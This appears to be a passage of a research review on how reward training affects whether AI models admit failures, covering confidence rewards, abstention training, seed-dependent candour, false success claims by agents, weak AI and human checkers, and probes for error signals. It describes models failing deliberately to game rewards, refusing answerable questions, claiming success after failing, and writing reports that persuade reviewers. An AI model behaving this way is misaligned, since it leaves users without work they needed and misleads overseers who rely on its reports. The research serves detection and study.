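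A badly designed confidence reward can even encourage a model to fail deliberately, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. If developers use the Brier score alone, a right answer with stated confidence $c$ gets a reward of $-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one gets $-c^2$. A model can then get the highest possible reward, 0, by deliberately answering wrongly and stating zero confidence. An honest attempt with an even chance of success and a stated confidence of 50% gets −0.25.

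The extra point that RLCR gives for a right answer removes this incentive to fail deliberately. A model that is right with probability $p$, and reports $p$ as its confidence, earns $p^2$ on average, so its reward rises whenever it is right more often. If developers double the weight of the Brier score, however, the average becomes $2p^2-p$. This is negative only on hard questions, where $p$ is below one half, and there the model again earns more by failing deliberately.

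Tan and colleagues found that models trained with unsafe rewards could learn to fail selectively, while models trained with safe rewards were less likely to. Such a model fails more often but marks its failures as doubtful. On the detectability view, ordinary reward training should do the opposite.

The safe Brier reward is also related to the exam with penalties. Tan and colleagues prove that a safe confidence reward can always be built by averaging the exam's scores over many thresholds and adding a constant for each outcome. The RLCR reward is one such average, with more weight on low thresholds. When a model states its confidence honestly, that single number effectively gives its decision at every threshold.

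### Penalties that stop a model answering

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that putting the exam's penalty straight into the training reward, so that the model learns when to abstain, can instead teach it to refuse everything.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and declining to answer scores 0. If the model is right 60% of the time, answering every question loses points on average, so training makes it decline more often. Ideally it would decline only when its chance of being right is below 75%. But the same weights control its behaviour on all questions, so training can also make it decline questions it would get right.

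Once a model rarely answers, it produces few right answers to reward, so training can do little to correct the mistake. Many developers add a KL penalty, which penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting version and should pull it back. Che and colleagues prove that, in the setting they analyse, this pull weakens by the same factor as the reward signal. Meanwhile, the average reward climbs from a negative number towards zero, so a developer watching the training curve would think the model was improving.

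After fewer than ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-weight model stopped answering questions that it could still solve. A larger model eventually recovered, but it was tested in only one run. The mathematical proof relies on simplifying assumptions that ordinary language models don't fully meet, so it is better evidence that the danger exists than of how often it occurs.

Che and colleagues recommend that the model answer every question during training and report its confidence each time. Developers would reward both correctness and calibration, and withhold low-confidence answers only when the model is in use. When Che and colleagues tested this approach, it improved both accuracy and calibration and let the model answer more questions.

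*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) instead kept abstention in the training and stated the threshold in the prompt. If a user sets a target of 75%, the model should answer only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. For a target $t$, the matching penalty for a wrong answer is $t/(1-t)$, or 3 points at 75%.

An earlier attempt at this produced a model that ignored the target, which He and colleagues attribute to a step in GRPO. Suppose half of the responses in a group are wrong answers and the other half are abstentions. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the wrong answers get −1 and the abstentions get +1, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. The model therefore can't learn from these groups to be more cautious when the target is higher. Che and colleagues found a similar effect when answers become rare.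 GRPO then acts as if the penalty for every error were 1 point, which moves the threshold to 50% regardless of what the developers intended.

He and colleagues removed the division and scaled the rewards so that the very large penalties at high targets would not dominate training. On eight sets of questions, a model with 4 billion weights abstained about 19% of the time when the target was 10%, and about 49% when it was 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still about nine points short of the 90% target.

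On average, wrong answers fell from about 26 to 10 per 100 questions, but right answers also fell, from about 55 to 41. By this rough estimate, nearly half of the additional abstentions withheld an answer that would have been right. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

### Twenty repeats of the same training

All the repairs described above reward something besides accuracy. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studies training that rewards only accuracy, starting from a model that already tends to admit failure. Unlike abstentions, these admissions come after the model has tried a problem and failed.

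The researchers' main task was Countdown, a number puzzle. The model gets four numbers and a target and must write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target, which a program can check exactly. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, to imitate 865 correct solutions and 135 honest reports of failure. They then trained it for 300 steps with a version of GRPO that rewarded only correct solutions. They repeated this second stage twenty times, changing only the random seed, which set the order of the problems and the random choices made while sampling answers.

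The researchers tested every trained model on the same twenty problems, with 24 responses to each. They chose problems that the starting model got wrong and admitted getting wrong, to ensure plenty of failures to study. To detect admissions, a program searched the failed responses for phrases such as "unable to find" or "closest". In an audit, a person agreed with the program's classification in 80 out of 97 cases, and the program never flagged an admission that the person thought was absent.

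The twenty models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems but disclosed between 26% and 90% of their failures. The standard deviation of the disclosure rate was 3.9 times that of the solve rate. The same pattern appeared on a broader set of 100 problems, where the models solved 65% to 78% and disclosed 13% to 93% of their failures, so the choice of problems didn't cause it.

When a model didn't disclose a failure, it either submitted a wrong answer without comment or claimed success. False claims of success made up 9% to 28% of failures, depending on the run. In one, the model correctly worked out that 18 − 5 − 3 is 10, wrote "Yes!", and then submitted a different expression that equals 15.

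On average, though, disclosure fell only slightly, from 67.7% for the starting model to 62.8% across the twenty runs. Ten runs ended above the starting model and ten below. Training left disclosure unconstrained rather than consistently suppressing it. The standard deviation across runs grew from 6 points after 15 steps to about 19 by step 300, and a run's rank at step 150 was a poor predictor of where it would finish.

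The spread supports one part of the detectability view, that how often a model fails and how often people notice can change separately. If a user can't check the arithmetic and relies on the model to admit its failures, the user's detection rate $d$ would be anywhere from 26% to 90%, depending on which of the twenty models the developers released, while the failure rate would be between 51% and 66%. The false alarm rate would be low for every model, because the models seldom admitted failure when their answer was correct (1.5% of the time, by a related measure). A model's accuracy wouldn't indicate how candid it was, since the two were essentially uncorrelated across runs.

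The stable average is evidence against the other part of the view, that reward training lowers $d$. If models reliably learned to hide their failures when trained with a perfect checker that ignores admissions, most of the runs should have ended with a lower $d$ than the starting model. In these runs, ignoring admissions did more to make candour unpredictable than to reduce it.

### How the runs came apart

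Feng and colleagues tested how small a difference could change the outcome of a training run. They kept the seed fixed and changed only how the computer divided each batch of 32 answers into smaller batches. Mathematically, this makes no difference to training, but computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits of a result. Across six ways of dividing the batch, disclosure ranged from 19% to 85%, while the solve rate stayed between 33% and 46%. When they repeated a run without changes, they got exactly the same model in all five attempts.

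The differences could also arise late in training. In another test, the researchers saved the complete state of a run at step 150 and continued it ten times, changing only the random choices in later sampling. The share of failures disclosed ranged from 11% to 88% across the ten continuations. This was the widest spread in eight such tests, and in a typical one the standard deviation was about 10 percentage points.

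Reward training can also change how often a model uses a phrase unrelated to failure. Feng and colleagues taught the starting model to write "Thanks for the question." in a randomly chosen half of its training examples. After reward training, the phrase appeared in 0% to 90% of responses, depending on the run. When they repeated the experiment with a marker in each prompt showing whether the phrase belonged there, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at step 300. The reward didn't depend on the phrase in either experiment. A clear rule for when to use the phrase kept its use stable, and the 135 honest reports of failure apparently didn't provide an equally clear rule for admitting failure.

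GRPO can also be expected to suppress admissions of failure, because it treats a response as a whole. When it makes a wrong answer less likely, it also makes the honest admission at the end less likely. Feng and colleagues found this pressure in all 517 of the relevant groups they examined. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, protecting the admission from the pressure raised disclosure by 19 points. But in later experiments with 15 or 20 pairs, they detected no effect on average disclosure, and removing the pressure entirely didn't make the runs more alike, so it doesn't explain most of what happened.

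### Other models and longer training

Feng and colleagues repeated the training with another family of models, with another task and with larger models. In the shortest-path task, the model has to find the shortest route through a small grid.

| Model and task | Runs | Problems solved | Failures disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 34–49% | 26–90% |
| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 20 | 38–49% | 7–90% |
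| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 46–61% | 0–99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 19 | 15–56% | 0–77% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Countdown | 8 | 30–62% | 6–63% |

In all the smaller models, accuracy was steady but disclosure was not. In the 7B and 32B runs, accuracy also varied a good deal. Those runs are evidence that disclosure remains unstable in larger models, but weaker evidence that it is much less stable than ability.

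In the 32B experiment, the researchers told the model in the prompt to report failures and didn't train it on any failure reports. This answers the objection that the habit of admitting failure in the other experiments was artificial because the researchers had only just trained it in. Before reward training, the model solved 29% of the problems and disclosed 64% of its failures. After reward training, the researchers estimated disclosure at between 17% and 100% across the eight runs, using blind readings to correct for the many admissions their phrase detector missed. Every run improved at the task, which contradicts the strong version of the detectability view on these problems, but disclosure rose in some runs and fell in others.

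When Feng and colleagues ran small tests on Gemma, Phi and a version of Qwen trained on another model's reasoning, with three runs each, they didn't find the same large spread in disclosure rates. Phi-4 disclosed most of its failures in every run, even though its solve rate varied. Disclosure rates also stayed within a fairly narrow range, 67% to 81%, across eight runs with a different training algorithm, PPO. But those models solved fewer problems, so the algorithm may not be the reason for the narrower range.

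The researchers continued three of the 1.5B runs from step 300 to step 600, and disclosure fell to 4%, 0% and 0%. Part of the fall was a change of wording, since a broader detector still found admissions in 10% to 22% of failures. Five 7B runs were still spread between 0% and 92% at step 600. If the three small runs are typical, longer training does suppress disclosure and the stable average at step 300 was temporary, but three runs are too few to tell.

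All of this comes from puzzles with exact answers and fixed sets of test problems. Feng and colleagues say they can't tell how common the effect is in deployed systems. They also can't tell whether a silent model failed to recognise its error or recognised it without saying so.

### Holding a model to its starting habits

Feng and colleagues also tried to preserve candour without rewarding it. They brought back a penalty for drifting from the starting model, like the KL penalty that Che and colleagues studied, but applied it only to wrong answers in the correct format. They call this reference anchoring.

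In the twenty 1.5B Countdown runs, anchoring reduced the standard deviation of disclosure from 18.9 to 8.9 points, but it also reduced the average solve rate by 6 points. Slower learning explains part of the smaller spread, since ordinary runs at a similar solve rate had a standard deviation of 13.9 points. On the shortest-path task, anchoring cut the spread to about 30% of its former level, and the solve rate fell by 8 points.

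Results were better with the 7B models. Over 19 matched pairs, the standard deviation of disclosure fell from 28 to 9 points, and the anchored models' solve rate was about 7 points higher. False claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, and silent wrong answers from 21% to 2%. Feng and colleagues caution that this result comes from one model on one task, and they don't conclude that anchoring has no downside in larger models.

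These 7B runs are also the study's best evidence that training on checkable answers can suppress disclosure. Measured by the phrase detector, the anchored models disclosed 80% of their failures on average, and the ordinary ones disclosed 32%. With a broader detector, the figures are 84% and 52%. Anchoring keeps a model close to where it began, so the most likely explanation is that the 7B models disclosed failures often at first and ordinary training made them do so less. At this size, the average disclosure rate did move in the direction that the detectability view predicts.

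The researchers then looked for a version that would reduce accuracy less. Anchoring only the end of the response, where the admission appears, didn't measurably steady how often the model admitted failure. But this covered so few tokens that the penalty may have been too weak. Anchoring only the reasoning in failed attempts worked about as well as the full method, but reduced accuracy just as much. That reasoning is also where the model learns to solve the problems, which may be why it is hard to keep the model candid without slowing its learning.

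Developers can also reward admissions directly, as OpenAI researchers did when they trained models to confess. But a reward can only strengthen something the model still does occasionally. In programming tests, Feng and colleagues found that once a model had stopped reporting its failures altogether, rewarding it for reporting them did not make it start again.

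## How well people and AI judges catch confident failures

When a model doesn't admit a failure, whoever checks its work has to find it. Their chances of doing so depend as much on their skills, time and access as on the work itself, as with the airline's missing $686 refund.

### Claims of success after a failure

The refund example comes from a study by Advani, who collected 9,876 runs by eight AI models from τ²-bench's public leaderboard. The models had failed in 1,730 of them. A program searched the last message of each failed run for phrases that claim success, such as "successfully" or "all set", and phrases that admit failure, such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human. By this count, 36% of the failures were false successes and 44% were honest failures. The rest were ambiguous because the message contained both kinds of phrase or neither. A person who read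 200 of the clear cases agreed with the program on 91.5% of them.

The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. That reasoning didn't prevent false successes, because it tended to consist of arguments that an action should have worked rather than checks on whether it had. All eight models had presumably been through reward training, so that training doesn't by itself determine how often false successes occur. Feng and colleagues found a similarly wide spread among models that differed only in their random seed.

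The share of failures that were false successes also varied by task. It was 45% in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where agents help a customer with a faulty device. The simulated telecom customer can check whether a fix has worked, whereas in the other two domains only the agent can change anything. Advani suggests that an independent check may suppress false claims. This is plausible, because an agent is unlikely to claim success just after the customer has reported that the phone still doesn't work. But the domains differ in other ways, and telecom produced only 15 false successes. Several of the program's search phrases also concern refunds, bookings and cancellations, so it may have missed some false claims about devices.

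### Word counts against AI judges

Developers who can't check every outcome often have a second model judge a run from its record. Advani tested five such judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on a sample of 295 runs. Each judged whether the agent had completed the task and gave a confidence level.

The main measure was again AUROC, which here shows how well a judge's ratings separated false successes from real ones. Guessing would score 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 0.64, and no judge scored above 0.65 with any of the prompts. A simple classifier that counts words and two-word phrases scored about 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data.

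The classifier had an advantage over the judges because Advani had trained it on thousands of runs labelled as false or real successes. It could learn which phrases tend to go with a missing refund, while a judge reads a confident message more or less as a customer would. The difference in scores is evidence that failures leave traces even in runs that end with a claim of success. Polished wording hides those traces better from evaluators who take the message at face value than from those who know how similar runs turned out. Someone has to check the database to label those earlier runs, and much of what a classifier learns from them doesn't carry over to new work. When Advani trained classifiers on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, the classifiers scored only between 0.66 and 0.70.

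The 0.83 may also overstate how well the classifier works. Advani identified false successes by phrases that claim success, so every false success contained one, but the real successes didn't have to. A classifier could therefore score higher just by recognising those phrases. Advani checked for this by removing the 30 most informative terms, which made almost no difference. A version without the last message also did nearly as well as one given only that message (0.924 against 0.934). However, these scores seem to come from tests that shared tasks with the training data, so the classifier could also have learned which tasks agents usually fail.

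Advani also reports that when each method flags the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier catches 72% of the false successes and the best judge only 13%. This comparison is unfair because the published figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes, against about 45% in the judge's. When nearly half the runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags one run in ten can catch only about 22% of them. AUROC is a better measure for comparing the two methods because it doesn't depend on the share of false successes. The classifier is also far from reliable. In 1,000 runs with 70 false successes, it would flag 100 runs, and about half of those flags would be false alarms.

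Advani repeated the comparison on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. Some of the agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they stop, so nobody has to interpret a message to decide whether they claimed success. In 76% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded "success". The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

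Every AppWorld run in the test had failed, so the scores measure how well an evaluator ranked false successes above honest failures, not how well it detected failure. The best classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54. A judge that correctly answered that none of the agents had completed the task would have scored about 0.5. The classifier's result shows that an agent's actions help predict whether it will claim success after failing. Only the τ²-bench result is evidence of how well evaluators tell failed runs from successful ones.

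### What misleads the judges

Advani argues that the judges scored poorly because they treat confident closing language as proof of completion. Three of the judges gave runs with success phrases a failure score 0.27 to 0.36 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs that ended with an admission. In a small direct test, GPT-4o rewrote honest closing messages as confident ones without changing the rest of each run. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each then changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs, about a quarter.

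Confident wording can't fully explain why the AI judges missed failures. When Advani removed the closing message, Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC rose only from 0.58 to 0.64, and DeepSeek-R1's fell slightly. When the judges saw only the customer's requests, the agent's actions and their results, with none of the agent's own words, the best score was 0.61. Adding the full task specification, including a list of the expected actions, to the complete record raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score to only 0.63. The judges apparently also had trouble working out from a list of actions whether the agent had done the job.

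The study is a single-author workshop paper, and newer models have replaced all five judges. It also doesn't compare models before and after reward training, so it can't show where the confident wording came from.

### What readers miss

Human readers do little better when they have only the text. Steyvers and colleagues had people read a model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was right. These estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 or 0.60 for each of the three models. Most of the readers knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, readers chose the model's answer 82% of the time and were right only 33% of the time when they chose a different one.

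In a second experiment, the explanations began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Readers were more confident in an answer when the stated certainty was higher. When Steyvers and colleagues selected only the cases in which the stated certainty matched the probability the model had assigned to its answer, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers evidently use hedges, so they lose useful information when a model stops hedging or hedges without regard to how likely it is to be right.

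In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the tone of explanations (hedged, neutral or confident) independently of their errors. Each of 800 people read one explanation of a model's moral judgement about a picture and a short text. Some explanations were sound, and the rest contained a deliberate omission, contradiction or invented detail. Readers reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Tone had no clear effect on how much readers agreed with the judgement or trusted the model.

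These percentages appear to include the sound explanations, because they average 46%, while readers reported errors in about 58% of the flawed explanations. Part of the fall may therefore come from fewer false alarms. Confident wording could have made readers less suspicious in general without making them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound. Wen and colleagues' comparison is stronger on this point, because their readers' overall error rate rose.

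The type of error mattered much more than the tone. Readers caught 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details but only 39% of the omissions. A contradiction is on the page for readers to object to, but they can notice an omission only if they know what should be there. Some readers may also have thought the omitted steps were too obvious to mention. Park and colleagues examined ordinary explanations from six models and found that omissions were the most common error. Omissions were also Greenblatt's main complaint about his agents' reports.

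Longer text doesn't always make errors harder to find. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 professionals judged 15 of GPT-5's answers to reasoning questions. The researchers had made seven of the answers wrong by changing the conclusion. Readers rejected an estimated 25% of the wrong answers when the text was short, 54% when it was medium-length and 31% when it was long. Seven wrong answers are too few to separate the effect of length from the difficulty of particular questions, and even the longest had only 150 words. Steyvers and colleagues found no benefit from length in a study of 179 readers, whose AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was.

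### Checkers who can open the work

People who can run an AI agent's code still miss defects in it, although being able to run the work or inspect its history should in principle make them better checkers than readers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks missed. People readily noticed the defect when the checks failed, but when the checks passed, they often missed it while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

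Giving people more information about the process doesn't guarantee better detection. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the usual list of steps and summaries, people missed small errors that had a large effect. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The amount of material may be part of the problem. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), a mainly qualitative study, found that evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser.

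Experts also miss errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They rejected 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the right ones, with an AUROC of 0.77. They caught 29% of the errors off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) report much larger differences between users. They used AI models to label about 21,000 real ChatGPT conversations for how skilfully the user worked with the system and whether anything had gone wrong. Invisible failures, where the conversation seemed to end well but hadn't met the user's need, made up 85.6% of failures among the least skilled users and 22.1% among the most skilled.

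The skilled users also set harder tasks, and 64% of their conversations contained a failure, compared with 24% for the least skilled. Multiplying these rates by the share of failures each group overlooked gives invisible failures in about 14% of the most skilled users' conversations and about 21% of the least skilled users'. The most skilled users were a quarter as likely to overlook a given failure, but the share of their conversations with an unnoticed failure was only about a third lower because they had more failures to notice. The link between skill and detection is also partly a matter of definition, since users were labeled skilled if they questioned and refined the AI's answers, and questioning an answer is one way a failure becomes visible.

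Users who suspect an error may still have trouble confirming it. Axios' May 2026 article *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study of professionals at Boston Consulting Group who tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they challenged answers they thought were wrong, the more the model's replies used persuasive tactics such as flattery.

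### What the checker knows to look for

An AI reviewer often does better when somebody tells it what might be wrong. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes having one AI review another's work. On fairly simple cases, a reviewer told to be critical and to distrust existing write-ups gave a reasonable picture. On harder ones, the first AI's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that the first AI had achieved something it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer was told to look for the exact type of cheating involved. When agents launched their own reviewers, they sometimes gave them instructions that led to less critical reviews.

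Reviewers' ratings could also be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. Greenblatt sometimes had several agents attempt the same task and had a reviewer choose the best result. If the reviewer can be persuaded, this method will tend to pick the runs that cheat, just as Zhou's judge picked convincing errors from a batch of answers.

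In two of Greenblatt's examples, whether an AI clearly reported a fault depended on what he asked. He had one AI merge several solutions to a problem and describe how they differed. It didn't clearly tell him that one of them was blatant cheating, but acknowledged this as soon as he asked. Another time, some AIs built a set of questions that were supposed to take several steps to answer, but the questions gave away the result of an intermediate step. An AI showed him a tidy sample without comment when he asked to see some of the data, but identified the problem immediately when he asked whether there were any issues.

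These are one user's experiences with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but Park and colleagues measured a similar effect. They had AI models look for the same kinds of planted errors that their human readers had looked for, and varied the instructions. The table gives the detection rate $d$ and the false alarm rate $a$ for several of the evaluators in these studies. The difference $d-a$ is zero for an evaluator that can't tell flawed work from sound work.

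| Evaluator | Type of error | $d$ | $a$ | $d-a$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers, Park and colleagues | Contradictions | 69.0% | 15.5% | 53.5 |
| Readers, Park and colleagues | Omissions | 39.4% | 15.5% | 23.9 |
| Experts, *EduPanel* | Wrong ratings | 44% | 10% | 34 |
| AI checker with a general prompt, Park and colleagues | Omissions | 31% | 20% | 11 |
| AI checker with a list of error types, Park and colleagues | Omissions | 79% | 20% | 59 |
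| AI checker with a prompt about omissions, Park and colleagues | Omissions | 90% | 50% | 40 |

With a general prompt, the AI checker found fewer omissions than the human readers did. Giving it a list of error types raised its detection rate by 48 points without raising its false alarm rate. That gain is about twice the largest fall in detection that Wen and colleagues measured after reward training, although the tasks were very different. An evaluator's instructions can thus matter as much as the polish of the work, so detection rates before and after training are comparable only if the instructions stay the same.

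The prompt about omissions raised detection further, to 90%, but the checker also rejected half of the sound explanations, so it became worse overall at telling sound explanations from flawed ones. Greenblatt had a similar problem with one of his AIs. When he asked it to look for issues in work that had none, it took the request as a hint that there was an issue and repeatedly asked him where it was.

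## Whether a model registers that it has failed

The model that did a piece of work has the fullest record of it, so it is well placed to warn the user when something has gone wrong. If the record shows a failure and the model reports success anyway, inability to do the task can't be the whole explanation, because admitting the failure should have been easy even if the task was too hard. Capability shortfall and learned performativity differ most sharply in how the model handles failures it recognises. A weak but honest model should report them, while a model trained to look successful may not.

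"Recognises" can mean several things, though. Suppose an airline's AI agent calls its refund tool and gets an error message. The evidence of failure is then in the text the model is processing, but it may or may not change anything inside the model. Researchers study this by checking whether the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, differ between failures and successes. The model may also be able to report that the refund failed if the customer asks. That doesn't mean it will report the failure unprompted, which a customer who suspects nothing depends on it to do.

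### Evidence in the model's own record

Sometimes the record of an agent's work plainly contradicts the agent's report. The script that Greenblatt's AI used to set up new machines printed errors, and the agent in Transluce's study received sixteen empty replies from a broken tool. Neither agent needed special insight to see that something was wrong.

In other cases, the model never produces evidence that its answer is wrong. Feng and colleagues show a failed attempt at a Countdown puzzle in which the model tried two combinations, added both up wrongly, and wrote "No" after each. It then submitted a third expression, which comes to 22, without working it out, so its output contains nothing about whether that answer was right.

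Training can teach a model to check its work. Feng and colleagues found that a model solving a four-by-four grid puzzle seldom checked its answers until they added examples of checking to its training. Afterwards, it could propose a grid, go through the entries, find a repeated value and state that its grid was wrong. A model that lacks this habit might not report an error because it never looked for one.

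### Signals of error in the activations

A model might also register an error without writing anything about it. To look for such signals, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from the model's activations, such as whether an answer will be right.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained a probe on 444 programming tasks to predict whether the first program written by Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, would pass its tests. The probe read the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and scored an AUROC of 0.88. Predicting from prompt length alone scored 0.66, but removing the influence of length from the activations lowered the probe's score only to 0.84.

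The probe may have been recognising hard tasks, since the tasks ranged from easy to hard and Di Cicco controlled only for length. A programmer who knew the model could also predict many of its failures from the tasks alone, without learning anything about what the model registered.

Difficulty can explain such results better for some questions than for others. *HARISSA* (2026), a study of self-checks for models that run on local machines, trained a classifier to predict from the question text alone whether the model would answer correctly. The classifier's AUROC was 0.74 on a set of reasoning puzzles, but only 0.53 on medical questions, where success depended on whether the model knew the particular fact. Activations from after the model answered predicted correctness better than those from before, so the later activations probably carried some information about the answer itself.

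Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, separated the two explanations more directly by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. The study used artificial logic problems to test a 2.6-billion-parameter model that had been through reinforcement learning. After 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, a probe predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.76. The model's probabilities for its own words scored 0.52. On a second set of questions, those probabilities combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe, so question difficulty could account for much of the probe's signal. But when Kirin compared two answers to the same question, the probe rated the right one higher 74% of the time, which difficulty can't explain.

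Much of this signal was also visible in the text. A language model that Kirin trained to read the same 48 tokens predicted the outcome about as well as the probe. Earlier versions of the study had a more basic problem, because the probe used activations from just before the line with the final answer. In 56% of the answers to one set of questions, the model had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe might have been checking a finished answer instead of predicting the outcome.

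Even a good probe shows only that an outsider can extract the information. Kirin notes that its results do not show that the model itself uses it, and several attempts to improve the model's answers with the signal all failed. The signal was more useful for deciding which answers to withhold: rejecting the 30% that the probe rated least promising raised accuracy on the rest by 4.2 percentage points. Developers could in principle use such a probe to warn users that an answer may be wrong, even if the model never does.

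The signal can also improve while the answers stay nearly the same. *HARISSA* trained a model to predict its own correctness, which made the activations after an answer more informative but barely changed its answers. The model's failure rate $f$ would therefore have stayed about level while its errors became easier to detect from its activations.

Wen and colleagues looked for a signal of error in a model trained on human approval and found almost nothing. They started from a method that Anthropic researchers had used on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed programs when a certain trigger appeared in its prompt. The method compares the activations for "yes" and "no" as answers to questions such as "Are you a helpful AI?", and uses the difference to score the model's programs. It had an AUROC of 99.3% on the sleeper agent. Wen and colleagues tried to improve the method and tested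 many settings, but the best version did little better than guessing on their own model.

The safer conclusion from this result is that a detector that works on deliberate sabotage may miss ordinary errors, not that their model failed to register its errors. A sleeper agent has a distinct mode for writing bad code, while a model that is simply wrong may have no such mode. Di Cicco trained on actual passes and failures, which is a more direct way to look for ordinary mistakes. The shortened texts that Chandna and colleagues discovered may also have left less to find, since a model that never received the relevant text has little basis for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

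### Wrong answers that a model could have recognised

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested whether internal signals affect a model's output. They gave three models prompts that often produce wrong answers, such as a request to name a politician born in New York City. If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", for example, they asked it in a separate conversation where she was born. They kept the wrong answers that the model's own replies contradicted, so that in principle it had the information to correct itself. They then had the model continue from the wrong answer to see whether it would retract the answer unprompted.

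| Model | Wrong answers taken back, questions about birthplace and profession | Wrong answers taken back, questions about celebrities' children |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

The models seldom took an answer back, but when they did, they were right to do so between 77% and 99% of the time.

Yang and Jia considered two explanations for the silence. The models might have treated their wrong answers as true at that moment, or they might have registered the error without expressing it. The researchers trained probes on other collections of true and false answers, then applied them to the models' own answers. The probes were poor at telling which of those answers were right, but much better at predicting which ones a model would take back. Judged by the probes' output, which Yang and Jia call the model's "belief", the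 models mostly believed their wrong answers as they gave them, even though they could contradict those answers in another conversation.

Yang and Jia also tested whether the signal had any effect by "steering" the models, which means adding a chosen pattern of numbers to their activations. When they steered the models towards doubt at the last token of the answer, the models took back more than 70% of their answers. Steering towards confidence reduced that share almost to zero. The 70% is a share of all answers, including correct ones, so the result shows that doubt leads to retraction but doesn't show that steering improved the models' judgement.

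Part of the effect came from checking, which the model's confidence had been preventing. On the questions about birthplace and profession, Llama 3.1 ended its response right after the answer 74% of the time. When steered towards doubt, it almost always wrote more, such as the person's birthplace, which could reveal the mistake.

Yang and Jia tested ordinary language models on short factual questions. They left out models that reason at length before answering, which often correct themselves along the way. An agent reporting on a long job is also in a different situation, because it may have a printed error in its record and need not recall any stored fact. Still, the study shows that a model can fail to mention an error it could identify in another setting, without any sign that it registered the error at the time.

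### What a direct question shows

In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt reports that after one of his agents claimed to be finished, he would ask it, "did you complete the full instructions?" The agent typically answered immediately that it had not.

He finds this partly reassuring, because the model didn't lie. But he thinks the model might have known "at some level" that it wasn't finishing the task, which would make its report worse than a mistake. He isn't sure the model could readily access this understanding when it wrote the report.

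Yang and Jia's results give a reason for that doubt. A question makes the model process its whole record again, this time with a prompt that points to the instructions. This may be the first time it compares the instructions with its work. The quick "no" shows that the evidence was in view and that the model could assess it when asked, but not what the model had registered a minute earlier.

The question may also be leading, as Greenblatt's request to look for issues once was, because people rarely ask whether a job is complete unless they suspect that it isn't. To judge how much evidence a "no" provides, we also need to know how often the model answers "no" when the job really is complete.

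We can treat asking a model whether it finished a job as an evaluator. Its detection rate $d$ is how often the model answers "no" after unfinished jobs, and its false alarm rate $a$ is how often it answers "no" after finished ones. Suppose $d$ is 95%. If $a$ is 5%, then $d-a$ is 90 points and the question is an excellent test. If $a$ is 70%, then $d-a$ is only 25 points, and most of the apparent candour is the model agreeing with a suspicious user. Greenblatt gives no counts for either rate.

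Developers who train models to admit errors can keep them from confessing every time by also training them to stand by correct answers. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models on short exchanges in which a factual answer is followed by a question such as "Were you telling the truth in your previous response?" In these examples, the model admits the error if its answer was wrong and stands by the answer if it was right.

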